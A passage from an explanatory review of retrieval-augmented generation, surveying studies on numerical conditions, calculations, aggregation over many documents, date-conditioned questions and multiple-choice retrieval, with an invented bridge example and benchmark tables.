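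"Less than" remained the condition on which NumColBERT compared worst with DeepQuant. BM25, which did well on Gujarat's accounts, was nearly useless here, as expected, since "over 40 million" shares no figure with "42.5 million". Specialised training also reduced some general ability. On MS MARCO's web searches, nDCG@10 was 0.436 for ColBERT and 0.321 for NumColBERT trained only on the news set. Adding web examples to the training raised NumColBERT's score to 0.415. Even with NumColBERT, the first 100 results on the news set contained only 87 per cent of the relevant sentences, so a question that asks for all the matching items would usually get an incomplete list.

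### Calculating from several numbers

To say how much more the Marlow Bridge cost than the Ostrey Bridge, a system needs both figures in the prompt and must subtract them correctly. Tamang and colleagues asked for the difference between Gujarat's fiscal deficit and its revenue surplus, which are 47 lines apart in the source report. Dense retrieval found only the surplus, and the generator rightly declined to answer. READ found both figures and calculated a difference of 30,021.95 crore, which does not appear in the source report.

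Small models often fail at the second step. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), Mistral-7B calculated financial measures correctly 29 per cent of the time and got none of the quarter-on-quarter changes right. When a figure fell from 25.64 to 23.22 billion dollars, a change of −9.44 per cent, it answered +6.83 per cent. The newer Ministral 3 8B was right 72 per cent of the time, and all its wrong answers about simple changes were missing the minus sign. Such answers look plausible, so a reader can easily miss the error.

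A common remedy is to have the model write a short program, such as `42.5 - 38.7`, and let a computer run it. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) compared a basic RAG system with one that runs code on FinQA, a set of questions about company reports. Arithmetic errors fell from 208 to 25. The second system also had a better retriever, but running code is the obvious cause of this drop. Total errors roughly halved, and 58.5 per cent of the remaining errors involved extracting the wrong data or combining several tables. Errors with several tables did not fall (76 before and 77 after).

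One model can plan the calculation and another can write the program. In *FinanceReasoning* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 worked out the steps and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned them into code, which corrected 91.7 per cent of the numerical calculation errors.

Running calculations as code does not correct a wrong formula. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) examined 100 errors by a system that already ran programs on FinQA. Retrieval caused 9 and faulty questions or reference answers caused 7. The other 84 were errors of logic, such as calculating a signed difference where the reference answer gave the absolute one. Some of these are arguably faults in the question, since someone who asks for "the difference in cost between the Ostrey and Marlow bridges" might accept either 3.8 or −3.8 million. Arithmetic is also a minor cause of errors when the documents are hard to read. In *FinMMDocR*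 (2025), which tests models on long financial documents with images, arithmetic caused 5 of 100 errors, and the most frequent problem was locating and reading the evidence.

Marking can hide mistakes of scale. *T²-RAGBench* (2025) accepts answers that differ from the reference by a power of ten, so that "42.5" and "42,500,000" both count. It divides the answer $a^*$ by the reference $a$ and removes the nearest power of ten:

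$$q=\frac{a^*}{a}\cdot 10^{-\mathrm{round}(\log_{10}(a^*/a))}$$

An answer passes if $q$ is close to 1. For an answer of 38.7 and a reference of 42.5, $q$ is 0.91, so a strict tolerance rejects the answer. But an answer of 4.25 million gives exactly 1 and passes, as would an amount in lakh that should have been in crore. It is safer to convert the answer and the reference to the same unit before comparing them, as Tamang and colleagues did.

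### Counting and averaging over many documents

A system that retrieves ten chunks gets at most ten of the 60 bridge costs, so it cannot calculate their average, however well it ranks the chunks. Retrieving 60 chunks is enough only if every cost ranks among the first 60 results. If each cost independently has a 98 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of finding all 60 is only 30 per cent.

A numerical answer can look sound even when data are missing. Koshorek, Granot and colleagues (2025), in *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions*, asked for the average number of goals scored at a football World Cup, using Wikipedia pages on 22 tournaments. The correct answer is 123.64. A dense retrieval system found totals for 13 tournaments and answered 133.8. A system that put as many documents as would fit into its prompt covered eight tournaments and answered 119.25. Both averaged correctly,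 but the retrieved text did not show how many tournaments were missing.

An agent that searches repeatedly has the same difficulty, because it has to decide when it has found everything. In *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote counting questions about 45 research papers, such as "How many datasets are used for multi-hop question answering?", and mixed the papers with unrelated ones. With GPT-4o-mini, plain RAG retrieved 0.8 per cent of the chunks that held the evidence, and the best of eight more elaborate systems, four of them agents, retrieved 9.2 per cent.

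Zhu and colleagues' own system filters the whole collection by keyword, loosens the filter if it has removed too much, and then checks the remaining chunks in batches. It retrieved 21.1 per cent of the evidence with GPT-4o-mini and 49.0 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-4o-mini, its counts were off by 3.2 on average, compared with 2.3 for plain RAG. The correct count is five or less in just over half of their questions, so guessing a small number often gives a small error. A test that scores only the count can therefore make a system look competent when it has found almost none of the evidence. When the collection contained no unrelated papers, the new system found 62.3 per cent of the evidence and also had the smallest average error, 2.7 against 3.5 for plain RAG.

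Putting all the documents in the prompt removes the limit on k, but the model then has to work through a long text. With a context of 128,000 tokens, the best model in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) scored 92.3 per cent on facts from single documents and 75.5 per cent on questions that combined several.

### Turning documents into records

Koshorek and colleagues avoid the limit by doing most of the reading before anyone asks a question. Their system, Structured RAG, works in four steps:

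1. A language model reads 12 sample documents and 10 sample questions and drafts a schema, a list of the attributes that the documents share. For the bridges it might contain the name, the opening date and the cost in million euros.
2. The model reads every document and fills in one record for each, which the system stores as a row in a database table.
3. When a question arrives, the model translates it into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The average cost becomes `SELECT AVG(cost) FROM bridges`, and the number of expensive bridges becomes `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM bridges WHERE cost > 40`.
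4. The database runs the query over all the rows, and the model writes an answer from the result.

The same table also handles conditions such as "over 40 million", which embeddings represent so poorly.

Koshorek and colleagues tested the system on 350 invented hotel pages, the World Cup pages and 50 questions from FinanceBench, which covers company filings. In one version the model inferred the schema, and in the other they supplied a schema with every attribute that the test questions needed. The table gives the percentage of answers that an LLM judge marked correct.

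| System | Hotels | World Cup | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval, 40 chunks | 33.1 | 67.6 | 59.8 |
| As many documents as fit in the prompt | 47.3 | 44.1 | 4.0 |
| OpenAI's file search | 18.4 | 56.6 | 59.3 |
| Structured RAG, inferred schema | 51.8 | 76.9 | 23.4 |
| Structured RAG, supplied schema | 89.9 | 85.6 | 72.5 |

The hotel pages are the cleanest test because no model could have seen them in training. OpenAI's o3, the generator in the first two systems, answered 4.9 per cent of the hotel questions without documents but 71.2 per cent of the World Cup questions. Dense retrieval scored 67.6 per cent on the World Cup, which is lower than the same model's score without documents. The hotel pages also suit Structured RAG unusually well, since a language model wrote each page from a record with a fixed list of attributes, and the system only had to turn the pages back into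 records.

The results with the inferred schema depend heavily on the first step, which sometimes left out attributes or described them too vaguely. For FinanceBench, the model described one attribute only as "The capital expenditure of the company", with no unit, so the value 1 meant a million for one company and a billion for another. The supplied schema fixes such problems, and Koshorek and colleagues say writing it took only a few hours. But they wrote it for the test questions, so its scores are closer to an upper limit than to what a new user should expect.

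The prompt-filling system would probably do better today, because some current models accept million-token prompts. The hotel pages (about 209,000 tokens) and the World Cup pages (about 415,000) were too long for o3 but would now fit. The FinanceBench filings, at nearly 40 million tokens, still would not.

A database query can also leave out data without warning. SQL's average function skips empty cells, so if the model failed to extract the cost of the Ostrey Bridge, the query would return the average of the other 59 costs, which would look just as exact. This gap is easy to check, unlike the World Cup answers, because a second query can count the empty cells.

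Structured RAG also assumes that every document describes the same kind of thing, but a ministry's folder may hold contracts and letters as well as bridge reports. For questions outside the schema, Koshorek and colleagues tried using the SQL query to select a set of documents and ordinary retrieval to search within them. This scored 70.2 per cent on all 150 FinanceBench questions, compared with 67.7 per cent for dense retrieval alone, or about four more questions.

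## Questions about dates and times

A date can be the answer to a question, as in "When did the Marlow Bridge open?", or a condition in it, as in "Had the Marlow Bridge opened by 2000?" It can also be implied, as in "What is the toll on the Marlow Bridge?", where the questioner wants today's toll.

Questions that ask for a date, such as RAGProbe's, are the easiest to search for, because the retriever can use the name and verb to find the passage that states the date. Questions with a date condition are harder because, as with "over 40 million euros", the value in the question (2000) doesn't occur in the passage that answers it (14 May 1998). When a question leaves its date unstated, the retriever has no date to match. If a 2012 report gives a toll as 2 euros and a 2024 report gives it as 3, both fit a question about the toll equally well. The system has to work out that the question is about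 the present and that the newer figure replaces the older one.

### Changing the condition but keeping the answer

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *MRAG*, built a test of date conditions called TempRAGEval. Three graduate students took questions from two public sets. SituatedQA has questions that people wrote, many about sports championships, and TimeQA has template questions about lesser-known people. The students altered them in four steps:

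1. They traced the answer to a dated fact in Wikipedia. For "Arnolfini Portrait was owned by whom between Jul 1842 and Nov 1842?", the fact is that the National Gallery has held the painting since 1842.
2. They put together a new time condition from an optional word such as "first" or "last", one of 11 relations such as "before", "since" or "as of", and a new date.
3. They rewrote the question around the condition without changing the answer. The example became a question about the portrait's last owner after 1700.
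4. They swapped questions to check each other's answers, and kept only those that two of them had validated.

Similarly, "Which bridge did the ministry open in May 1998?" could become "What was the first bridge the ministry opened after 1997?" The answer is still the Marlow Bridge.

TempRAGEval has 243 original questions and 757 altered ones, with up to two gold passages for each. The systems searched a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. A dense retriever, Contriever, found 1,000 passages, and a reranker built on the language model Gemma reordered the first 100.

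On the SituatedQA part, the top passage contained the answer for 85.8 per cent of the original questions and 54.7 per cent of the altered ones. This measure, answer recall, can overstate retrieval quality, because a passage can contain the right name by chance. The top passage was a gold passage for 45.0 per cent of the original questions and 20.3 per cent of the altered ones. These figures may be too low, because the students marked at most two passages per question and others may also have held the evidence.

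The altered questions require comparing dates and the originals did not, so the fall does not show that rewording alone confuses the retriever. The originals were also unusually easy. Zhang and colleagues note that the dates in these questions line up directly with the dates of the answers, so simple matching often succeeds. There are 120 originals and 380 altered questions, so the two groups are not strictly paired either.

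For the altered questions, answer recall rose from 54.7 per cent for the top passage to 82.6 per cent for the top five and 94.0 per cent for the top 20. Altering the questions therefore mainly harmed the ranking of passages, which matters most for systems that pass only a few chunks to the generator.

### The exact-date shortcut

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues kept the topic fixed and varied the relation in the question ("before", "after" or "as of") and the date in the passage. They recorded the similarity scores from Contriever and two rerankers, Gemma and the small MiniLM model. All three gave their highest scores to passages with the same year as the question, whatever the relation.

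Suppose the ministry also opened a third bridge, the Tarrow Bridge, on 3 March 1997.

| Passage | Answers "Which bridge opened before 1997?" | Answers "Which bridge opened after 1997?" |
|---|---|---|
| The Ostrey Bridge opened on 9 October 1996 | Yes | No |
| The Tarrow Bridge opened on 3 March 1997 | No | No |
| The Marlow Bridge opened on 14 May 1998 | No | Yes |

A retriever that favours the matching year puts the Tarrow Bridge passage first for both questions, which is wrong both times. Contriever and MiniLM also showed similar patterns of scores for "before" and "after". Such a retriever would rank the other two passages in roughly the same order in both searches, although the questions call for opposite orders.

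The scores were also unusually high when the day and month matched but the year did not. If someone asks whether the Marlow Bridge had opened by 9 October 2000, the Ostrey report scores higher than it should because it mentions 9 October of a different year. Passages with no date scored even lower than passages with an irrelevant one. The Gemma reranker handled "after" fairly well, giving later dates consistently high scores, but for "before" and "as of" it scored earlier dates too low.

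The same pattern appears in real searches. One question was which two teammates had hit the most home runs in a season as of 1988. The Gemma reranker's top passage mentioned 1988 but was about a father and son. The correct passage, about a record from 1961, ranked seventh.

*TEMPS* (2026) traces the weakness to the language models inside dense retrievers, whose training text has few explicit time expressions and only coarse dates. Newer retrievers still have it. *Q-TIE* (2026) gives the example of a retriever trained for time-sensitive questions. When asked who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry one year before 1926, it focused on "1926" and returned a document from a different category. *Do Retrieval Ranking Models Capture Event Order?* (2026) tested queries that specify the order of several events and found that state-of-the-art retrievers and rerankers did only slightly better than word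 matching.

### Scoring the topic and the time separately

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, MRAG, needs no training. A language model splits the question into its main content ("the ministry's first bridge") and its time condition ("after 1997"). The retriever and reranker use only the main content, so the year cannot skew their results. MRAG then cuts the best passages into sentences. Because an event and its date may appear in different sentences, a language model also condenses each of the top five passages into one sentence.

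MRAG gives each sentence two scores. The semantic score measures how close the sentence is to the question's main content. The temporal score comes from a fixed formula for the type of condition. The six types combine "first" or "last" with "before", "after" or "between". For "last" and "before 1981", a sentence dated 1970 gets a temporal score of about 0.9. MRAG multiplies the two scores and passes on the passages that contain the best sentences.

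For a question about the first bridge after 1997, the Marlow sentence should score well on both topic and date, while the Tarrow and Ostrey sentences match only the topic. The method can still fail when a sentence has several dates, because MRAG keeps the highest temporal score among them. For example, "The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1996 and was repainted in 1999" would score well on date because of 1999, even though the bridge opened before 1997.

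The table compares MRAG with the Gemma reranker. The retrieval scores cover the altered questions, and the answer scores cover each part's 500 questions. All figures are percentages. The figures without retrieval are for models told to reason step by step.

| Measure | Part | No retrieval | Gemma reranker | MRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the top passage | SituatedQA | | 54.7 | 61.3 |
| Answer in the top passage | TimeQA | | 46.7 | 58.6 |
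| Gold passage on top | SituatedQA | | 20.3 | 31.1 |
| Gold passage on top | TimeQA | | 26.0 | 37.1 |
| Exact answer, Llama 3.1 8B | SituatedQA | 49.6 | 60.0 | 65.8 |
| Exact answer, Llama 3.1 8B | TimeQA | 16.8 | 44.0 | 49.2 |
| Exact answer, Llama 3.1 70B | SituatedQA | 69.0 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| Exact answer, Llama 3.1 70B | TimeQA | 33.2 | 54.4 | 58.0 |

MRAG improved every measure, but on the SituatedQA part, altering the conditions had lowered answer recall by 31.1 points and MRAG recovered only 6.6 of them. On the TimeQA part, its lead falls from 11.1 points to 3.7 when the baseline is NV-Embed, another reranker, which ranked a gold passage first for 33.4 per cent of questions.

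Retrieval made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 70B on SituatedQA, whose questions are about popular subjects. The model could evidently answer many of them without it. On TimeQA, whose questions are about obscure people, the same model gained more than 20 points from retrieval, and MRAG added a few more. Questions about a ministry's private reports are more like those in TimeQA.

MRAG took 2.33 seconds per question, compared with 1.03 for the Gemma reranker. Its summaries can also introduce errors. For example, the language model summarized a passage about the Anaheim Ducks winning a play-off series in 2009 as saying that they won the Stanley Cup that year, when they won it in 2007. To limit the effect of these errors, MRAG gives the generator the original passages instead of the summaries.

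### Adding the date to the embedding

Another approach is to train the retriever to use dates. Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025), in *TempRetriever*, encode the question's date and the passage's publication date as separate vectors. They tried adding, subtracting and multiplying the text and date vectors, and also joining them end to end, which worked best overall. With joined vectors, the similarity score splits into two parts:

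$$[\mathbf{q};\mathbf{t}_q]\cdot[\mathbf{p};\mathbf{t}_p]=\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{t}_q\cdot\mathbf{t}_p$$

Here $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{p}$ are the text vectors of the question and the passage, and $\mathbf{t}_q$ and $\mathbf{t}_p$ are their date vectors. The second term depends only on the two dates, so it is the same for "before 1997" and "after 1997". The retriever can learn from it that articles published around the question's date are more likely to contain the answer, but not whether to look before or after that date.

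That suits the test, which used questions with a single explicit date and two newspaper archives. The share of questions whose top passage contained the answer rose from 63.0 to 69.8 per cent on the *New York Times* archive and from 45.7 to 50.1 per cent on American newspapers from 1800 to 1920. Simply writing the date after the text barely helped.

The answers improved much less. With the top passage in its prompt, Llama 3 8B matched the reference exactly for 38.2 per cent of the *New York Times* questions with the ordinary retriever and 39.3 per cent with TempRetriever. The ordinary retriever already put the answer in the top passage for 63 per cent of questions, so many of the misses must have come from how the model read the passage or how strictly its answers were marked.

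In *Q-TIE*'s comparison, a system using TempRetriever answered 33.8 per cent of time-sensitive questions correctly, compared with 32.9 per cent for plain Contriever and 45.1 per cent for *Q-TIE*'s own reranker. Training for time can also narrow a search too much. *Efficient Temporal-aware Matryoshka Adaptation for Temporal Information Retrieval* (2026) found that its time-aware embeddings performed poorly on questions that combined a time condition with other inferences. Ordinary embeddings did better on these questions when they could return many results, because they retrieved a broader range of related text.

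### Filtering by a date window

A system can also discard passages whose dates are too far from the one in the question. TempoRAG, described in *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar, 2026), chooses the allowed gap based on the kind of date. It first classifies the question as current, historical or timeless. For a historical question that gives only a year, it accepts passages within one year on either side. If it finds none, it widens this window to 1.75 years, then 2.875, and finally 4. The window starts at about four months on either side for an exact calendar date and five years for a decade. A passage also counts as a match if it states a range that includes the date, such as "in service from 1998 to 2015" for a question about 2005.

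This works for "in 2005" but not for open-ended conditions. TempoRAG turns "before June 2010" into the three years that end in that month. The Marlow Bridge opened in 1998, so it meets the condition but falls outside even the widest window, which is eight years. TempoRAG has no rule for phrases such as "since 2010".

Agarwal and colleagues compared the share of exactly correct answers on 77 template questions and on 193 questions about six entities, such as the chief executive of Apple.

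| System | 77 template questions | 193 questions about six entities |
|---|---|---|
| No use of dates | 0.649 | 0.332 |
| Score falls with distance in years | 0.662 | 0.358 |
| Fixed window of two years either side | 0.935 | 0.684 |
| TempoRAG | 0.948 | 0.762 |

Using a date window made a large difference. On the template questions, TempoRAG answered only one more correctly than the fixed window did. On questions about the six entities, it answered 15 more correctly, and the fixed window got none right that TempoRAG got wrong. That difference is too large to be chance. Agarwal and colleagues held these entities out of one set of training questions, but the classifier they used had been trained on another set that included them, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar subjects.

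TempoRAG's adaptive window does not explain its lead over the fixed-window system. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the adaptive window with a fixed two-year one, the scores stayed at 0.948 and 0.762. They credit most of TempoRAG's gains to its sentence selection and to a filter that keeps only passages about the right entity, but the fixed-window system had both, so these don't explain the lead either. The most likely cause is the ranking inside the window. TempoRAG ranks passages first by closeness in date, while the fixed-window system combines closeness in date with similarity of meaning.

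Every system in this test used a simple program that copies answers out of passages, not a language model. A language model might ignore passages from the wrong year without a filter, in which case the filter would help less. The filter also needs correct dates. On 500 TimeQA questions, the sentence that TempoRAG selected contained the answer 29.6 per cent of the time, compared with 27.0 per cent for the fixed window, a difference that chance could explain. In that collection, 22 per cent of the chunks were dated with either a placeholder or the subject's year of birth. The ministry would have a similar problem if it filtered by the date of each report, because a 2015 inspection report may record the 1998 opening.

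### When the question has no date

Gade and Jetcheva (2024), in *It's About Time*, use the example "Who won the Wimbledon Men's championship?" If someone asks this on 31 December 2019, a system that attaches the date to the question can match "2019" to the right passage. A day later, the attached year is 2020 and the search fails, although the answer is the same.

Their system, TempRALM, adds a recency score to the similarity score. The recency score is proportional to

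$$\frac{1}{t_q-t_d}$$

where $t_q$ is the date of the question and $t_d$ the date of the passage. The system rescales this score to the range of the similarity scores and discards passages dated after the question. On a collection of tennis results it did up to 74 per cent better than the same system without the recency score.

The formula's scores differ widely among new passages but hardly at all among old ones. With time in days, passages 10 and 100 days old score 0.1 and 0.01. Passages five and eight years old score about 0.0005 and 0.0003, a gap more than 400 times smaller. If the ministry last changed its toll five years ago, a passage giving the current toll would score only slightly higher than one giving the previous toll.

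The tennis collection was also favourable because each passage described one match and had its date, so the newest relevant passage was always the right one. In a mixed folder, the newest passage about tolls might be an anniversary article that gives the toll from 1998. Agarwal and colleagues make the same point about TempoRAG, which also prefers the latest date for current questions.

A recency score can do harm when the question is not about the present. "What did the Marlow Bridge cost?" has no date, and its answer never changes. A system therefore has to recognise which undated questions mean "now". Agarwal and colleagues trained a new classifier for this on labels from simple text patterns. It agreed with those labels almost perfectly, but it correctly classified only 12 of 36 questions written to break the patterns, such as current questions without a word like "now" and timeless questions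 that contain a year. After they relabelled the training questions with a language model and added a rule about years, it got 32 right. The rule was needed because the language model had labelled many questions about years from 2015 to 2021 as current. The first version also made TempoRAG skip necessary searches, which cut the share of exact answers on the template questions to 0.740. The improved version restored it to 0.948, but on all three test sets it only matched TempoRAG's original classifier, which relies on a hand-written list of questions that need no search.

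Other undated questions are about a particular past event, such as "Who opened the Marlow Bridge?" For these, TempRetriever guesses the year from the wording. The guess was right 20 per cent of the time and was off by 3.5 years on average. Using guessed dates brought no reliable gain. One version of TempRetriever found the answer in its top passage for 45.0 per cent of validation questions, compared with 43.1 per cent for ordinary dense retrieval. On the test questions, it did so for 41.7 per cent, compared with 41.9 per cent for ordinary retrieval.

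### What models do with dates on their own

The generator also has to handle dates, and Wallat and colleagues tested this without retrieval on six models from 2024 or earlier. They replaced years with relative dates, and also tried removing the year from questions. Without the year, the models lost 40 to 49 per cent of the answers they had got right. Some loss is expected, because "Who was prime minister?" has many correct answers. But the models kept more than half, so they could answer many supposedly time-sensitive questions without using the date.

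In another test, Wallat and colleagues put the wrong year in the question and checked whether the model still gave the original answer. GPT-4 gave that answer for 43.1 per cent of questions with the right year, 17.0 per cent when the year was off by five and 13.3 per cent when it was off by one or ten. They suggest that recurring events such as elections explain the pattern. But for all six models, the figures for one year and ten years are identical or differ by 0.1 points, which looks more like an error in the table.

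The models were better at dating events than at putting them in order. GPT-4 gave the right year for 77.0 per cent of major events, but it correctly ordered only 70.1 per cent of pairs ten years apart and 86.6 per cent of pairs a century apart. Llama 3.1 8B dated 52.8 per cent of events to the right year but stayed near 50 per cent on ordering at every distance, no better than guessing. The study did not test "before" and "after" conditions in questions, but a model that orders events this badly may also misjudge whether 14 May 1998 falls before a deadline. As with arithmetic, a system can avoid the risk by having the model extract the date and a program make the comparison.

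Wallat and colleagues also found that clearer dates help. GPT-4 correctly answered 27.8 per cent of a new set of questions when they had no date, 32.3 per cent when they had a relative date such as "17 years ago", 42.2 per cent when they gave the year, and 43.5 per cent when the year came at the start. A RAG system could put the year in the question before searching, which would also give the retriever a year to match.

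Some date errors may begin with tokenisation, which can split 2034 into four digits. *Date Fragments* (2025) found that heavier splitting predicted drops in accuracy of up to ten points. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the effect depends on the language. In date arithmetic, the correlation between splitting and accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa but only −0.17 in English. It suggests that models learn to reassemble split dates in English because they are so common in English text. For English documents, tokenisation is therefore probably a minor cause of errors.

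### When retrieval adds little

Some questions about time need evidence from several periods. *TEMPO* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,730 such questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, on subjects from history to cryptocurrency. The questions average about 300 words and ask, for example, how something has changed since 2017. The best of 12 retrievers, DiVeR, scored 32.0 out of 100 on nDCG@10, and BM25 scored 10.8. Questions that compared periods or asked about trends were the hardest, and DiVeR scored 23.9 on them.

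Removing the time expressions from the questions had little effect on retrieval. DiVeR's score fell from 32.0 to 29.9, and BM25's did not fall. With only the time expressions left, DiVeR scored 17.7. In questions this long, the retrievers rely mostly on the topic.

Abdallah and colleagues then had Llama 3 70B answer the questions, and GPT-4o marked the answers from 0 to 100 by how much of the reference they covered.

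| Documents given to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 77.3 |
| Gold documents | 80.5 |
| Found by DiVeR | 75.6 |
| Found by BGE, a dense retriever | 74.8 |
| Found by BM25 | 73.8 |

All three retrievers made the answers slightly worse. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that documents from the wrong period mislead the model, but they did not test this directly. Even the gold documents added only 3.2 points, so retrieval had little room to improve the scores. The model may have scored high without documents because it had seen many of these public posts in training, or because the judge was lenient.

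## Multiple-choice and yes/no questions

If a question asks "When did the Marlow Bridge open?" and lists four dates, including the correct one, the model only has to recognise the answer. It can also rule out dates that look wrong and guess among the rest. The dates will affect the search if the system includes them in the query. A yes/no question narrows the choice further, to two possible answers.

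### Correcting a score for guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of four-option questions and guesses at random on the others. Its accuracy $A$ is then

$$A=k+\frac{1-k}{4},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{4A-1}{3}$$

In RAGProbe, the five systems that Sivasothy and colleagues tested got 71 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, which gives a $k$ of about 61 per cent. Without lucky guesses, they would have failed on 39 per cent of these questions instead of 29, almost the same as the 40 per cent failure rate on date questions.

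The correction works less well for individual systems. Rag-stack got 30 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, so its $k$ is only 7 per cent, although it correctly answered about a quarter of the number and date questions, which had no options. The corrected failure rate of the other four systems is 26 per cent, below their rates for dates (31 per cent) and numbers (38 per cent). Each form had only 30 questions, and the facts differed between forms, so either gap could come from the questions themselves.

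An examiner can correct for guessing in the marking. With four options, taking off a third of a mark for each wrong answer makes a random guess worth nothing on average. For RAGProbe this gives 71 − 29/3, or 61 per cent again. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, recommend combining such penalties with the option to skip a question, which also rewards a model for skipping questions it can't answer.

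### Guessing is rarely blind

The formula assumes that a model is equally likely to choose any of the four options when it doesn't know the answer. *AfriEconQA* gives good reason to doubt this. Without any documents, its four models chose the right option 70 to 78 per cent of the time, so by the formula they knew 61 to 71 per cent of the answers. On factoid questions from the same reports, also without documents, they scored only 0.03 to 0.17. A bias towards one letter can't explain the difference, because even the most common correct letter, C, was right for only 28 per cent of questions.

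If GPT-5.5 knew 17 per cent of the multiple-choice answers, in line with its factoid score, it would have to choose correctly on about 73 per cent of the rest to reach 78 per cent overall. Ruling out two options and guessing between the others would give only 50 per cent on those. Balepur and colleagues note that one way to find out whether the options give the answer away is to show them to a model without the question and see whether it still beats chance.

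### Putting the options into the search

A system can use the options in its search in several ways.

| Search query | Bridge example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | "When did the Marlow Bridge open?" | The results fit the topic but don't help to choose between the options |
| Question and all options | The question followed by all four dates | Three wrong dates pull the search away from the right passage |
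| One search per option | Four queries, each with one date | Some results resemble wrong options |

In *HYPER*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval using the question alone as the search query, with four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters answering medical exam questions. It lowered accuracy for every model on both question sets. Average accuracy fell from 71.0 to 69.1 per cent on MedQA and from 78.6 to 77.5 per cent on MMLU-Med. GPT-4.1 rated 70 per cent of the texts retrieved for MedQA as not useful for reaching the right answer. In one example, the question is which disease can make a newborn severely anaemic. A passage that links a disease to severe anaemia matches the topic, but it doesn't settle the question unless it also says when the anaemia begins.

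Adding all the options to the query can make the search worse. Singh and Shrivastava (2025), in *Options-Aware Dense Retrieval for Multiple-Choice query Answering*, studied questions about texts of around 5,000 tokens. They used as a benchmark the sentences that a dense retriever finds when the query contains the question and the correct option. Searching with the question alone found 53.6 per cent of those sentences, and adding all the options reduced this to 50.3 per cent.

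They then trained the retriever on sets of three queries. For the bridge question, these would be:

1. the question with 14 May 1998, the correct date;
2. the question with all four dates;
3. the question with the three wrong dates.

Training moves the embedding of the second query towards the first and pushes the third away. The model learns to embed a query with all its options roughly as if it contained only the right one. The overlap with the ideal search rose to 62.1 per cent. With a small reading model, DeBERTaV3-base, accuracy was 51.6 per cent, against 44.6 per cent when the untrained retriever used the question alone. Singh and Shrivastava did not train a retriever on questions without options, so some of the gain could come from the extra training alone.

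In *How to Discover Knowledge for FutureG*, Conger, Scollar and colleagues (2026) ran one search for each of a question's four options, adding the option to the question, then pooled the results and removed duplicates. Their 13,952 questions come from specifications for O-RAN, a set of open standards for mobile networks. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on the 9,570 questions of medium difficulty when the models answered directly.

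| Model | No retrieval | Question only | One search per option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.4 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.4 | 77.1 | 78.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.5 | 81.9 | 87.2 |

Searching separately for each option helped every model, and when the models reasoned step by step, the gain over searching with the question alone was 3.6 to 5.3 points. The running times suggest that the gain didn't come simply from the four searches supplying more text. Qwen 2.5 took 1.79 seconds per question with the single search and 1.81 with the pooled results, compared with 0.31 without retrieval, so the prompts were probably about the same length. However, the questions favour the method. A language model wrote each one from a chunk of the specifications, so the correct option is likely to repeat that chunk's vocabulary.

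Chang and colleagues use the options to plan the search instead. Their system, HYPER, first has the model guess an answer, then writes three queries. These are meant to find evidence that supports the guess, facts that separate the leading options, and the meaning of key details in the question. The generator receives the retrieved passages but not the guess. Average accuracy rose to 75.0 per cent on MedQA and 81.1 per cent on MMLU-Med.

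The options account for only part of this gain. When the planner was not given them, accuracy fell to 73.1 and 79.9 per cent. A simpler system that searches with several rewordings of the question gained about a point or less from having the options. Planning around a guess can also reduce accuracy when the guess is wrong, as it was in 27 per cent of cases. HYPER answered 39.8 per cent of these correctly, compared with 41.9 per cent for the rewordings, and repeated its wrong guess in 41 per cent of them.

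None of these gains carry over directly to ordinary use, because people rarely supply four candidate answers. For an open question, a system would have to generate the candidates first, and using generated answers as search queries has already proved risky on financial reports.

### The same problem in several formats

Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, put the same 300 school maths problems and 300 deduction problems into several formats. They tested five models from 2024 or earlier, without retrieval. The multiple-choice versions had five options, the last being "Something else". The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on the maths problems.

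| Model | Short answer | Five options, a listed number is right | Five options, "Something else" is right | True/false, "true" is right | True/false, "false" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 91.3 | 97.7 | 93.0 | 97.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6 | 83.7 | 16.7 | 75.7 | 96.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3 | 77.3 | 19.0 | 73.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 58.7 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 98.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.0 | 10.7 | 5.3 | 47.7 | 37.0 |

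The true/false columns show that an unbalanced test can be misleading. Gemma almost always answered "true", so it got 98 per cent of the true statements right and 10 per cent of the false ones. Its average is 54 per cent, barely better than guessing at random. GPT-3.5 tended to answer "false". A set of yes/no questions therefore needs about as many "no" answers as "yes" answers, and a separate score for each.

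The wording of the two answers also matters. When the right answer was the positive one, GPT-3.5 scored 75.7 per cent choosing between "true" and "false" but 49.0 per cent choosing between "yes" and "no". The difference almost disappeared (scores of 80.3 and 80.0 per cent) when it was told to solve the problem before choosing. Without that instruction, models often chose first and reasoned afterwards.

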